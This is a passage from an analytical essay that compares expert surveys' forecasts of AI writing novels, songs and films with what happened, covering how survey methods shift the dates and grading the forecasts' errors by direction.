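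Progress in language models probably explains part of the change. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 296 researchers, most of them surveyed in late 2019, whose forecast for the novel was 2034. It suggests that Transformer-based language models had made researchers more optimistic.

The 2019 survey also set a harder condition than the 2016 survey. The 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. The 2019 survey asked when someone would have achieved it and made it public. A later date in 2019 could have reflected only the extra wait, but an earlier one must reflect a change in beliefs.

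Later surveys went back to asking about feasibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 survey and on one of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The abstract of its 2024 preprint gives at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could create a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one. According to TIME (2024), the same researchers thought AI would more likely than not write bestselling fiction within ten years, or by 2033.

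AI Impacts published a fourth round of its survey in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers its forecast of a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. A year earlier, the forecast date was 2047. "Every task" includes writing novels and songs, so the forecast implies that both will be feasible by then, but it doesn't indicate which will come first or by how much.

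The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys had no question about when AI would make a video from a written description, so they contain no forecast of generated film clips to check. The closest question was about filming a scene and having AI show it from a new angle. The median forecast was 2026 in the 2016 survey and 2027 in the 2022 survey. Alexander lists this task as achieved in 2021 in one table and as still open in another.

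### Why one survey can give two dates

Zhang and colleagues also recalculated the 2016 forecast for the novel and got 2059, 13 years later than Alexander's figure. Everyone who reported the survey had to turn individual answers into one date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that this means fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

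Suppose three researchers give a 90%, a 60% and a 0% chance that AI will write a bestseller by 2040. The average is 50%, so a method based on the average puts the date at 2040. The median is 60%, so a method based on the median puts it earlier. With other answers, the median could give a later date than the average.

Whether a forecast was right can depend on how its date is calculated. In 2019 the AI system Pluribus beat top professionals at poker. By Alexander's figures, the researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected this in 2019, the correct year. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the same researchers had expected it in mid-2021, two years too late.

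Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents what year an event would reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it would be by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34.

It is unclear which way the choice of respondents biases the results. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio reports the opposite worry, that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to.

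### Hits, films and bestsellers as evidence

The dates researchers gave in 2016 for songs had arrived by late 2026. The charts can't settle whether those forecasts were right, because they were about what would be feasible, and a laboratory might be able to produce a hit but never try. A song can also reach the charts for reasons that have little to do with how well a machine composes.

"Heart on My Sleeve", released in 2023 under the name Ghostwriter, imitated the rapper Drake. Sequoia Capital called it a "chart-topping hit" but didn't say which chart. Before counting the song towards any milestone, a forecaster would need to know who wrote the words and the tune. If a person wrote both and AI supplied only the voice, the song shows that AI can imitate a singer, but not that it can write a catchy chorus. Some listeners may also have played the song out of curiosity about a fake Drake, so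 its popularity may not reflect its quality.

Counting hits is also misleading when many songs are released. Suppose one AI song in 100,000 reaches a chart, through luck or promotion, compared with one in 10,000 songs by people. If users upload a million AI songs, about ten will chart. News reports about those ten hits would look like proof that AI had caught up, although an AI song was still only a tenth as likely to chart as a song by a person. The share of songs that chart is a better measure than the number, but calculating it requires counting the songs that failed.

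Rules can also hold the number down, because a song kept off a site can't sell there, however good it is. Woodbridge and O'Hare note that the music site Bandcamp banned AI music in January 2026.

In September 2025 the company Particle6 presented Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress, at the Zurich Film Festival and announced that talent agencies were in talks about representing her. The American actors' union replied that she was "not an actor", and well-known performers protested within days. Here too, the publicity is evidence that a synthetic actress can attract attention, but not that she can hold an audience for 90 minutes.

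Whether a film uses AI is too weak a test, because most films would now pass it. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite an Adobe survey of 16,000 creators, 86% of whom used generative AI. Adobe sells such tools and had an interest in a high figure, but even if the true share were half that, "made with AI" would be nearly useless as a category. Ricón's terms avoid this problem by ruling out manual steps between the prompt and the finished film. They also use review scores instead of ticket sales, which reduces the influence of marketing, though a film is unlikely to get 2,000 reviews without any promotion.

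Books are the hardest case, because readers can't see how the author worked. A novel written by AI might sell because a celebrity put her name on it, while a better one by an unknown author could sell 40 copies. Bestseller lists count purchases, which most buyers make before reading the book.

For a fairer test of hit songs, a record company could release 200 songs under invented names, half of them made entirely by AI, and give each the same promotion budget. It could then compare how many listeners returned to the AI songs and to the human ones. The equivalent test for novels would be a blind comparison of complete books. Readers have already preferred short AI passages to those by trained writers, but a bestseller has to keep them interested for several hundred pages.

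### Errors by direction

The table sorts the forecasts by the kind of error. Some appear twice because they contained more than one claim.

| Error | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Too late | Sequoia on intern-level code; Ricón on complex software; the 2016 and 2022 surveys on simple Python code; the 2022 survey on school essays |
| Too early | Ricón on legible text, if "solved" means that every leading model can do it |
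| Wrong order | Sequoia, which expected code and Hollywood-quality video at about the same time; the 2022 survey; the investors who expected AI to replace artists long before programmers |
| Unclear wording | Holz on real-time output; Ricón on posts and news; Sequoia on replacing or complementing human work; the surveys on hit songs |
| No clear error | Ricón on films and engineering; Alexander on complex pictures; the 2016 survey on school essays |
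| Not yet due | Holz on game worlds; the surveys on bestselling novels |

The order of events was particularly hard to predict. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to achieve the 2022 survey's milestones and the order in which it did. A correlation of zero would be no better than random. This is a serious problem for extending a trend from one domain to another, because such a forecast depends on knowing which domain comes first and by how much.

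In five of the six clear errors in timing, the forecast date was too late. That is too little evidence to conclude that people underestimate generative AI, or that every forecast should be moved a few years earlier. If errors were equally likely in both directions, at least five out of six would be too late about 11% of the time. Four of the five also concern code, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

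Grading forecasts before their dates have passed also biases the count toward events that came early. If an event forecast for 2030 has already happened, the forecast was too late, but nobody can call a forecast for 2030 too early until that year is over. Alexander's grading of the 2022 survey is an extreme case. He found nine milestones that came earlier than the researchers expected and none that came later, but he graded them in 2023 and the earliest median date was 2024, so none could have come later. Better evidence of an error is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Well-calibrated forecasters would expect at most about three such surprises among 32 milestones. However, several of the eight came from a single event, the release of ChatGPT.

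The direction of the error also depends on the period. Zhang and colleagues calculated that researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected about four of their milestones to happen by the start of 2022, and only two did. Those surveyed in 2019 had expected 1.65, and one happened. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but neither suggests that researchers were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much too little progress, AI experts somewhat too little, and the heads of AI companies slightly too much. His comparison covers AI in general rather than songs or films.

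These forecasts are not a random sample. Sequoia and Ricón are easy to grade because they publicly corrected themselves. A company that predicted AI blockbusters by 2024 has little reason to publicize its mistake, so forecasts with dates that were too early may be harder to find. A researcher would need around 50 independent timing errors to show reliably that 70% of them, rather than half, predicted too late a date. The table has six, and none concerns a song or a film.
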